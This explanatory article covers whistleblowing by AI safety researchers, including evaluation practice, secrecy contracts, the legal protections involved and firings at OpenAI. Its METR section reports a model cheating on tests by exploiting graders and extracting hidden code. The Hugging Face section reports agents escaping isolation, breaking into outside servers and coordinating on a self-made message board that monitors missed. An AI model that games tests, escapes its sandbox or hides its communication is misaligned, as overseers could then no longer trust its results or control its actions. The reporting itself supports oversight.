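# Whistleblowing and informal networks among AI safety researchers who doubt their employers' evaluations

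## Safety evaluations, employee doubts and the law of secrecy

Whistleblowers in AI safety are current or former employees, contractors and outside testers who disclose non-public information suggesting that an AI company's models are more dangerous, or its checks on them weaker, than it has said publicly. Much of this information concerns safety evaluations, which test what a model can do and what it tends to do. The company uses these tests to decide whether to train the model further, use it or release it. It describes the tests and its conclusions about risk in a public document called a system card, but hardly anyone outside the company can check the card because the company keeps the unreleased versions of the model, the transcripts and the abandoned test runs.

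The subject drew wide attention in 2024, when news broke that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between keeping equity they had already earned and refusing to make a lasting promise not to criticise the company. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default. California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, protects them mainly when they report a breach of the law, and a poor safety evaluation can be legal.

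### How an evaluation becomes a decision

Companies publish safety frameworks, which are rules linking evaluation results to required safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model at the High level could widen existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the Critical level could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and must also have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, recommends which safeguards are sufficient. By November 2026, OpenAI had also described, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a safety review at each step from research on isolated computers, through use by its own staff, to public release. The advisory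 group "may" review those decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but OpenAI does not promise there that either will do so every time.

The result that enters this process depends on a series of smaller choices. Testers first design or pick tasks to stand in for the danger, since they can't let a model attack a real power grid. They then try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. A model that refuses many requests or lacks the right tools will look weaker than it would in the hands of a determined attacker, so testers turn off refusals, supply software and devote computing power to long attempts. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, summarise what the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI expects at this stage: versions of the model with minimal guardrails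 where they exist, documentation, enough staff and computing power, and a recommended twenty business days or more of access before release. Someone must then decide what counts as a success and score the attempts before the company can compare the scores with its threshold and write the system card.

Comparing test results with a threshold is less exact than the word "threshold" suggests. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises it, covers a model that can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. A score on a set of hacking puzzles does not directly show whether a model can do this. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased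 model, and paused any work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements. A company with the same preliminary scores could have written, just as accurately, that its tests had not established Critical capability, and it would not have had to stop any work. Companies can also change the thresholds. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported the same month that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it.

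### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

A single scoring choice can outweigh everything else in an evaluation. In June 2026 METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR calculated this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people anything from a few minutes to a whole day.

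GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected such attempts more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same standard set-up, and had to decide how to handle them.

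| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The estimates vary so widely because they depend mostly on the long tasks. If a model completes a ten-hour task by stealing the answer, counting the attempt as a failure lowers the horizon to below about ten hours. Counting it as a success can leave almost no tasks that the model fails more than half the time, so the estimate has to be extrapolated far beyond the longest task in the set. Discarding the attempt loses data, and METR found that it had no data at all for several of the most informative long tasks.

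Each treatment has some justification. A model that steals the answer can be counted as failing because it has not done the work. But it might have been able to do the work honestly, in which case a failure understates its ability, and breaking into a test environment is itself a relevant skill for someone worried about danger. METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. Its earlier evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had produced a much clearer result, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

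METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This may well be right, but it rests on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in capabilities, because METR's intended measurement had not produced a usable number. METR explained this clearly in its post, whereas readers of a system card have to trust the company to do the same.

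METR tested the model under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to reveal confidential information, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR reports an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. It also warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An outside tester, like an employee, can therefore be bound by confidentiality and may not be free to publish its doubts.

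### The break-in at Hugging Face

When a model cheats on an evaluation, it can affect systems outside the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had run the evaluation without the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity, because it wanted to estimate the models' maximum ability. The danger therefore came partly from following standard practice for eliciting a model's abilities.

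In the ExploitGym benchmark, a model must exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Some of the 898 tasks may be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of them, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents (models acting on their own over many steps) discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. The agents got from their isolated environment onto the internet and searched other companies' computers for solutions. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents gained nothing from this. Most already had the right answer but believed that the grading program would also check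 how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

The weeks before the break-in are more instructive about whistleblowing than the break-in itself. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the same board, according to Axios. On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. When OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board or understand what the communication between agents meant. The internal team's observation had never reached the people who could have acted on it, though nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone silenced the team.

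OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also commissioned an outside analysis from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the May observation and the June alert, which the public knows about because OpenAI chose to include them in its report.

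### What insiders doubt, and whom they can tell

Lack of time is the simplest complaint and the easiest to document. A tester who had the model for four days can compare that with the twenty business days in the European code. Complaints about weak tests take more explaining. The tasks may be too easy or too few, or the testers may have put so little effort into eliciting the model's capabilities that a low score reflects only that lack of effort.

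Doubts about evaluations are harder to resolve when models can recognise that they are being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environment. METR was somewhat reassured by the model's open misbehaviour, arguing that a company able to catch clumsy cheating would probably also catch something worse. But if a later model misbehaves much less, it may have improved, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR holds that ordinary testing before release cannot distinguish these possibilities without deep access to the company's internal systems, which is mostly limited to employees.

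A system card can also draw a stronger conclusion than the data support, such as reporting that a model had not crossed a threshold when the testers could not tell whether it had. An insider who has seen both the raw results and the draft card is well placed to notice this, and may be the only person who is.

Someone with such a doubt can take it to a manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate. This is the fastest way to stop a bad release, but the Hugging Face case shows that it is not reliable. They can also go to a government body. Kodama and Chen list the California Attorney General, federal authorities and the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models in the EU. An intermediary, an independent organisation that advises insiders or passes on their information without naming them, can help someone who does not yet know whether the worry is serious or the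 disclosure lawful. Talking to other colleagues tests whether anyone shares the doubt, but it also means more people know who raised it. Going to the press reaches the public directly. Kodama and Chen advise seeing a lawyer before using internal channels or going to outside authorities.

### Contracts, trade secrets and dismissal

Under the American default of at-will employment, an employer may dismiss an employee for any reason or none unless a contract or statute provides otherwise. Federal law makes exceptions for particular industries, such as railways and food processing, and state courts typically forbid dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy. In *Whistleblower Protections*, its guidance for Californian employers, CalChamber accepts that firing someone for reporting a violation of the law would probably be wrongful there even without a statute. But so much depends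 on how a particular court reads the facts that, as the Institute for Law & AI observes, even an employee with a lawyer has difficulty predicting the outcome.

Contracts make a whistleblower's position worse. Technology companies often require broad NDAs, and sometimes non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticising the company even on the basis of public facts. Courts occasionally refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but the whistleblower only learns whether a court will do so after the company has sued. A contract that a court might not enforce can therefore still keep people quiet.

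Trade-secret law applies even to someone who has signed nothing. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to protect. Unpublished test results and methods could well qualify. Under the federal statute, theft of a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison. The crime requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, so it does not easily cover a researcher who sends a test report to a regulator. A civil suit seems a more likely threat than prosecution.

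Since 2016, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) has provided immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law for some disclosures. It covers anyone who discloses a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers filing the secret under seal in a lawsuit. Employers must mention the immunity in any contract governing confidential information, including contracts with contractors and consultants. An employer that doesn't cannot recover exemplary damages or attorney's fees from the person it failed to notify.

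The immunity does not excuse unauthorised access to files. Its wording also limits it to trade-secret law. It does not mention claims for breach of an NDA, and it does not by itself stop an employer from dismissing the whistleblower.

California Labor Code section 1102.5 is the statute that matters most to AI employees facing dismissal. As published by FindLaw, it forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee who gives information to a public agency (including the police), a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation, so an employee who is honestly and reasonably mistaken is still protected. The section also protects people who have reported nothing if the employer retaliates because it believes they have or may. An employer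 that violates the section may owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, and the California Labor Commissioner's Office's workplace notice, *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, also lists reinstatement and lost wages as remedies.

Section 1102.5 has two limits for evaluation researchers. It protects employees, so it is unclear whether it covers an independent testing organisation. Under subdivision (g), it also does not apply to an employer's actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets. Researchers have good reason to ask a lawyer how that exception fits with the federal immunity before disclosing anything.

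| Route | Section 1102.5 (retaliation) | 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) (trade secrets) |
|---|---|---|
| Manager, or colleague with authority to act | Covered, for a suspected violation | Not listed, though the secret stays in the company |
| Government | Covered, for a suspected violation | Covered, if in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation |
| Intermediary | Not listed | Covered if a lawyer; otherwise perhaps, as an indirect route to an official |
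| Other colleagues | Not listed | Not listed |
| Press | Not listed | Not listed |

### Two legal tests applied to one weak evaluation

Both statutes protect only reports that someone has broken a law or rule. Other laws protect reports of a substantial and specific danger, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Bullock and Arnold (2025) list examples in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a draft of that name. Federal employees are protected if they reasonably believe the danger exists, and Illinois employees if they believe in good faith that it does. Railway workers have a similar protection for reports of hazardous conditions.

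Suppose a company gives its testers one week with a new model. They run some standard tasks and make little effort to elicit its full capabilities. One tester finds that a little jailbreaking, or wording requests to get around the safeguards, makes the model extremely helpful to someone building a biological weapon. The company adds a filter that she thinks anyone could evade, then releases the model. The system card accurately describes the company's tests. No rule binding the company required a longer test or a better filter.

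She writes to the California Attorney General and the company fires her. Under the violation-of-law test she has no case, since she cannot name a law that she had cause to think the company had broken. The trade-secret immunity fails her for the same reason, so she may face a lawsuit on top of the dismissal. She would have to look elsewhere: to a court's view of public policy, or to California's SB 53, which, as Kodama and Chen explain, protects California-based risk-assessment staff at frontier developers if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, discuss a harsher case, in which the model can plan devastating cyberattacks and the company also misrepresents its test results to the public, and even there they considered it highly uncertain that the company had acted unlawfully. (SB 53 has since made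 some false statements about catastrophic risk a violation.)

Under the substantial-danger test, it does not matter whether the evaluation was lawful. The researcher would have to show that she reasonably believed the danger was serious and specific. She can, because she knows what the model did, how she got it to do so, and that the public now has access to it.

The usual objection to the wider test is that it would let a disgruntled employee take technical secrets to a competitor, or publish a dangerous capability for others to copy. The Institute for Law & AI answers that a law could limit protection to reports made to a designated government office. The Californian draft seemed to favour a compromise that would protect reports of danger only where the company had violated its own policies. Bullock and Arnold point out that this would reward companies for having weak policies.

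If the tester had found no jailbreak, her complaint would be only that one week was too short for anyone to find anything. Most of the doubts that insiders have about evaluations are more like this. The danger she fears may be substantial, but she can hardly call it specific, because the tests that would have specified it were not run. Bullock and Arnold expect that a federal bill with very similar wording would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. The substantial-danger test might therefore do very little for a researcher who knows only that nobody looked properly, although it would greatly help one who has seen a model do something alarming.

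## OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Until May 2024, the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign was a more immediate problem than the gaps in the statutes for researchers who left with doubts about its evaluations. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), an article for the news site Vox, revealed the terms on 17 May. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on keeping far more powerful AI safe, had resigned that week, and people outside the company were wondering why former employees would not talk.

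### What departing staff had to sign

The exit agreement combined an NDA with a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. The NDA covered the exit agreement itself, so former employees violated the NDA if they admitted that the exit agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

Start-ups give employees equity, a stake in the company, as part of their pay. They grant it in instalments, each of which "vests" when the employee has worked long enough to own it. Business Insider noted that equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, since people accept a lower salary in the hope that the shares will be worth millions. Employees who quit usually lose whatever has not yet vested, but taking back vested equity means taking back pay they have already earned. The Californian employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes called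 OpenAI's threat to do so "egregious and unusual".

Former employees soon leaked hundreds of pages of the paperwork. OpenAI's separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their vested equity. In two cases the exit documents expired after only seven days, and OpenAI resisted when people asked for more time to find a lawyer. A representative told one of them that not signing could affect their equity.

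In exchange for a promise of silence, OpenAI offered employees only equity they already owned. A contract normally requires each side to give something, so a court might well have refused to enforce this agreement. But few people would risk most of their savings on that after a week's thought, and most of the former employees signed.

One departing employee who refused to sign consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped telling him that he could lose his equity units and said instead that he would not be able to sell them. Because OpenAI was private, its staff had to wait for a tender offer, in which a company lets employees sell some of their shares to investors. The founding documents of the company that held the employees' equity gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could take part, and allowed it to reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero.

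Being excluded from tender offers can hurt an employee almost as much as having her equity cancelled. If she has $2 million in units she can't sell, she can't use them to buy a house, and she gets nothing if the company fails before it lists its shares. OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken away anyone's vested equity. The threat could also keep employees quiet without OpenAI carrying it out. If an employee thinks she has a one-in-five chance of losing the $2 million, refusing to sign carries an expected loss of $400,000, while most of the benefit of her speaking freely goes to other people.

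The secrecy of the agreement misled outsiders too. Former safety researchers had signed the same terms whether they were contented or worried, and none could mention those terms, so nobody could infer much from their silence about OpenAI. Outsiders who didn't know this might have concluded that the researchers had little to criticise.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. He resigned two years later, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence, and refused to sign the exit agreement. TIME put the equity at stake at about $2 million. In a discussion about rewarding him, started by the user simeon_c on the online forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity would have been at least 85% of his family's net worth. He explained that this total included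 the equity, so the family had given up more than five times what it kept.

He still could not disclose everything he knew, because he had accepted confidentiality terms when he joined. He had kept only the right to criticise. He admitted he wasn't sure yet what he wanted to say, and that media attention scared him a little.

The forum's users disagreed about how to help the next person in his position. simeon_c wanted the funders of AI safety work to repay part of the loss, so that others would also refuse to sign. Another user thought the money would do more good if it were spent on a lawsuit, because a ruling that OpenAI could not take vested equity would reassure every former employee, including those who had never heard of a compensation fund, and OpenAI would not keep the money. But a lawsuit would have needed a plaintiff, and anyone who had already signed had a strong reason not to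 volunteer.

They also argued about whether signing should count against a person. A user who had signed OpenAI's NDAs three times, for a month's work, an event and a talk, considered ordinary confidentiality reasonable. He objected to secret non-disparagement agreements, which he thought should disqualify people from roles where others might take their silence about a company as approval. Another user replied that ordinary NDAs also keep people from sharing things the agreements don't cover, because people who are unsure what is covered tend to share nothing about the organisation. This uncertainty is probably the larger problem for researchers who doubt evaluations. A researcher can express a low opinion of her former employer without breaking an NDA, but she can't easily explain why a particular test was unsound without describing the test.

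### OpenAI's apology and withdrawal

The day after Piper's article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling equity. As Fortune (2024) reported, he wrote that OpenAI had never used it, that he should have known about it but hadn't, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier.

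Altman's account soon came into question. Business Insider reported from the leaked documents that on 10 April 2023 he had signed the holding company's incorporation papers, which contained the equity terms, though his signature does not prove that he read them. In an April 2025 court declaration, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of lying directly to employees about how much he knew. But Fortune (2025) also noted that Markov by then worked at Anthropic, a competitor, and he made the declaration in support of a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The provision had been in place for about five years, and OpenAI publicly abandoned it only after a journalist had seen it.

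Within a week of the article, OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork. It also released former employees from the clause unless the company had promised not to criticise them in return, an exception that probably applied mostly to senior people who had negotiated their exits. It wrote to them that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. If OpenAI kept its word, Kokotajlo did not lose his equity, though he had good reason to expect to when he refused to sign.

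OpenAI made a weaker commitment on share sales. A spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. Legislators have since proposed banning equity clawbacks by law.

The sums have also grown. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people. Individual awards vary widely, but the average for a single year is now close to everything Kokotajlo thought he was giving up. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, interviewed Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months. Ho had about $700,000 in shares, a large part of his wealth, which he could not sell until OpenAI went public and a further waiting period had passed. He still said publicly that the leading AI companies were overvalued.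 An employee who had signed the old agreement could hardly have risked that, although Ho was discussing share prices and did not need to reveal how OpenAI tests its models.

### The four principles of the "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after Piper's article, a group of current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the companies know a great deal about what their models can do and how adequate their safeguards are, but have only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Without effective government oversight, they wrote, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements barred them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem.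 Ordinary whistleblower protection did not cover many of the risks that worried them because it focuses on illegal activity.

They asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by hindering any vested economic benefit.
2. The company will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns about risk with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
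3. The company will support open criticism and let current and former employees raise these concerns with the same bodies or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories had evidently learned from the exit agreements. "Hindering" a benefit would include keeping someone out of a tender offer as well as cancelling their shares. The word "verifiably" sets a demanding standard, because an employee would have to be able to check for herself that the company could not identify her. The company could not suppress a concern by ignoring it, because the concern could go to regulators and an independent organisation as well as the board.

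The promise not to punish people who publish confidential information is the hardest for a company to accept, and the signatories qualified it. They would avoid releasing confidential details unnecessarily, and once an adequate anonymous process existed, they would use it first. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go to the public. They did not explain who would decide that a process had failed. A board might investigate a researcher's concern properly and conclude that she was wrong, and she might consider that a failure. The signatories also did not explain how the promise fits with trade secret protection. The results of an unpublished evaluation may be a trade secret and also the confidential information that the public most needs.

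Thirteen people signed the letter, six of them anonymously. Eleven came from OpenAI: four anonymous current employees, two anonymous former employees, and five former employees who gave their names (Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler). The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who then worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

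No current OpenAI employee signed the "Right to Warn" letter by name, even though the company had withdrawn its non-disparagement clause two weeks earlier. All but one of the named signatories had already left the companies. The signatories wrote that some of them feared various kinds of retaliation, and a current employee could still lose her job and unvested shares. Too few people signed to show much about opinion inside the companies.

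Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the group offered few specific allegations. Kokotajlo made only one in the newspaper article announcing the letter. He said some of the staff thought that Microsoft had not tested a new version of GPT-4 properly before adding it to Bing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements might explain why the charges seemed thin. This is plausible, since OpenAI had given up its right to punish criticism but not its right to confidentiality. But it is hard to test, because a group with no serious evidence could offer the same explanation. Employees have since written more open letters, but a letter cannot settle this problem unless somebody can examine the evidence without exposing its source.

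### The complaint to the SEC

In the summer of 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates investment markets, that OpenAI's agreements were themselves illegal. Their lawyers followed up with a letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made the complaint public on 13 July. The lawyers wrote on behalf of "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, so OpenAI could not tell how many there were.

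*Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements*, published by the lawyers' firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, lists the four violations they alleged. They said that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that employees needed the company's consent to disclose confidential information to federal authorities. They also said that employees had to keep the agreements containing the violations secret and give up the rewards Congress created for successful whistleblowers. The consent requirement seems the most damaging in practice, since an employee who asks permission to talk to the government identifies herself to her employer before she has reported anything.

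OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights, Legal Dive reported. The SEC would not confirm or deny that it had received a complaint, according to ThePrint. On 1 August, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who has campaigned against restrictive NDAs for years, wrote to Altman to ask for the revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had sought to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, whether OpenAI had let them, and how many SEC investigations it had faced. The complaint's claims remain allegations by lawyers acting for one side.

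They relied mainly on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011. The rule, as given in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids any person to "take any action to impede" someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement for that purpose, with an exception for certain information related to the legal representation of a client.

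The obstruction is therefore a civil offence in itself, and the SEC does not have to show that the company committed fraud or that the agreement stopped a particular report. The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015, against the engineering company KBR, over a confidentiality statement that predated the law behind the rule. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Rule 21F-17 Violations* records that KBR had to correct the wording, contact employees who had signed it and pay $130,000. The same law firm represented the whistleblower in that case, and its letter about OpenAI cited the case to argue that the SEC should act even though OpenAI was already changing its contracts. A $130,000 penalty would have been negligible for a company worth about $80 billion, but the SEC had fined J.P. Morgan's securities business $18 million in January 2024.

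OpenAI was not publicly traded, which raises the question of whether a securities rule applied to it. Bishop, in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*, noted that the rule's wording could seemingly apply to anyone. Private companies also sell shares to investors and can defraud them.

The rule's greater limitation is that it covers only reports to the SEC about securities violations, so it doesn't help someone who wants to tell a journalist or another safety researcher that a model is dangerous. OpenAI could probably have complied by adding a sentence that allowed employees to contact the SEC, while still forbidding them for life to criticise the company anywhere else.

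### What a stock-market listing changes

Rule 21F-17 removes an obstacle to reporting but does not by itself get a dismissed employee her job back. The Dodd-Frank Act, one of two statutes that deal with retaliation, bars employers from retaliating against people who give the SEC information about possible securities violations (SEC, 2011). It also rewards people whose original information leads to successful enforcement.

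Congress passed the other statute, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other listed companies. Its whistleblower section, 18 U.S.C. 1514A, applies to companies with securities registered with the SEC and to subsidiaries included in their accounts. The employee must reasonably believe that she is reporting securities fraud, certain other frauds or a breach of an SEC rule. Unlike Dodd-Frank, the section also protects an employee who has told only her manager. She normally has 180 days from the retaliation to complain to the Department of Labor, and can win reinstatement, back pay with interest and her legal costs. She cannot waive these rights, and her employer cannot enforce an earlier agreement to take such disputes to private arbitration.

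| | Rule 21F-17 | Dodd-Frank | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 1514A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to private companies | Yes, on its wording | Yes | Generally no |
| Who must receive the report | SEC staff | SEC | Federal agency, Congress, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate |
| What the company may not do | Obstruct the report, including by contract | Retaliate | Retaliate |

Google, Meta and Microsoft have long been listed companies. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed a registration statement with the SEC, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. An Anthropic researcher who tells her manager that the company is misleading investors about an evaluation can therefore now rely on Sarbanes-Oxley. A researcher at a private company would need to go to the SEC itself to get Dodd-Frank's protection.

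The listing also gradually reduces the company's control over its employees' shares. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that most existing shareholders had agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, or until about mid-May 2027. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Someone with $2 million in vested shares could thus sell $200,000 worth immediately and the rest by the spring, without waiting for the company to invite her to a tender offer. After that, a threat like the one OpenAI made in 2024 would have much less force.

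A dismissed researcher would still normally lose her unvested shares, which at a fast-growing company may be worth more than her salary. If she knows that a release depends on an unsound test and sells shares before the public finds out, she may also be committing insider trading. That would give an employer who wants to dismiss her a lawful reason to do so.

### When a misleading evaluation also misleads investors

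Because securities law protects reports about fraud, a researcher at a listed company has to connect her doubt about an evaluation to the interests of shareholders. This is often easier at an AI company than it sounds. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Investors in a company with such large commitments have an interest in whether it can sell its next model.

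The tester who jailbroke a model into helping with a biological weapon had no case under the violation-of-law test, because the system card described her company's one week of tests accurately. Suppose instead that her employer is publicly traded and the card describes several weeks of expert testing in which nobody got meaningful help from the model. That account is a false statement of fact, and she can contradict it from her own notes.

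A false statement counts as securities fraud only if it would matter to a reasonable investor. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), judges weigh the likelihood of an uncertain harm against its size. Suppose the company expects $60 billion in revenue next year, $12 billion of it from this model, and there is a one-in-four chance that the truth would force it to withdraw the model for six months. Withdrawal would cost $6 billion, so the expected loss is $1.5 billion, or 2.5% of revenue, and many investors would want to know. If the model were a minor product bringing in $60 million, the expected loss would be $7.5 million, which hardly any investors would notice. However, there is no fixed percentage at which a loss becomes important, and lawsuits could make even the minor product matter.

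The people responsible must also have known the statement was false, or been reckless about it. This is fairly easy to argue if the tester sent them her results before they approved the card. Finally, the statement must have some connection with the buying and selling of shares. A system card is not a financial document, but investors read it, and the connection becomes much clearer if the company repeats the claim in a prospectus or annual report. The tester is protected from retaliation without having to prove any of this, as long as she reasonably believes it was fraud and reports it to one of the recipients the statute lists.

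A true statement can also mislead. Suppose a listed company obtained METR's three widely different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and published only the lowest as a measure of what its model could do. The number would be accurate, but investors would get a false impression of how much the company knew. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court distinguished half-truths like this, which can amount to fraud under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, from pure silence, which cannot.

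Companies therefore have a reason to publish less about their evaluations. The stock listing would not help the tester in the original version of her case either, because a company that accurately describes a poor evaluation does not deceive anyone who buys its shares.

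## Dismissals at OpenAI after internal warnings

A dismissed employee who sues under section 1102.5 or Sarbanes-Oxley has to connect the dismissal to her report. Her employer will almost always give another reason, and it holds most of the emails and personnel records that would show why she was dismissed. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 and Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in January 2026. Both had raised concerns inside the company. OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner for a leak and Beiermeister for sexual discrimination, and both reject the explanation. Neither side's account has been established in either case.

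### Aschenbrenner's memo and the document he shared

Woo and Palazzolo first reported the firings in The Information, a technology news site. A person with knowledge of the matter had told them that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. It wasn't clear what either of them had leaked. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner gave his own account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

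He said he had written a memo in 2023 calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its algorithmic secrets or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He showed it to a few colleagues and leaders, who mostly found it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board apparently pressed the company's leaders about security. The leaders were very unhappy with him, and human resources gave him an official warning.

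The alleged leak concerned a different document, which Aschenbrenner had spent a day writing. It set out ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he had sent it to three outside researchers for comment. More than six months later, a company lawyer questioned him about his views on AI and his and his team's loyalty to OpenAI. The company searched his digital records, found the document and dismissed him. When he asked which part was confidential, the company cited a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness.

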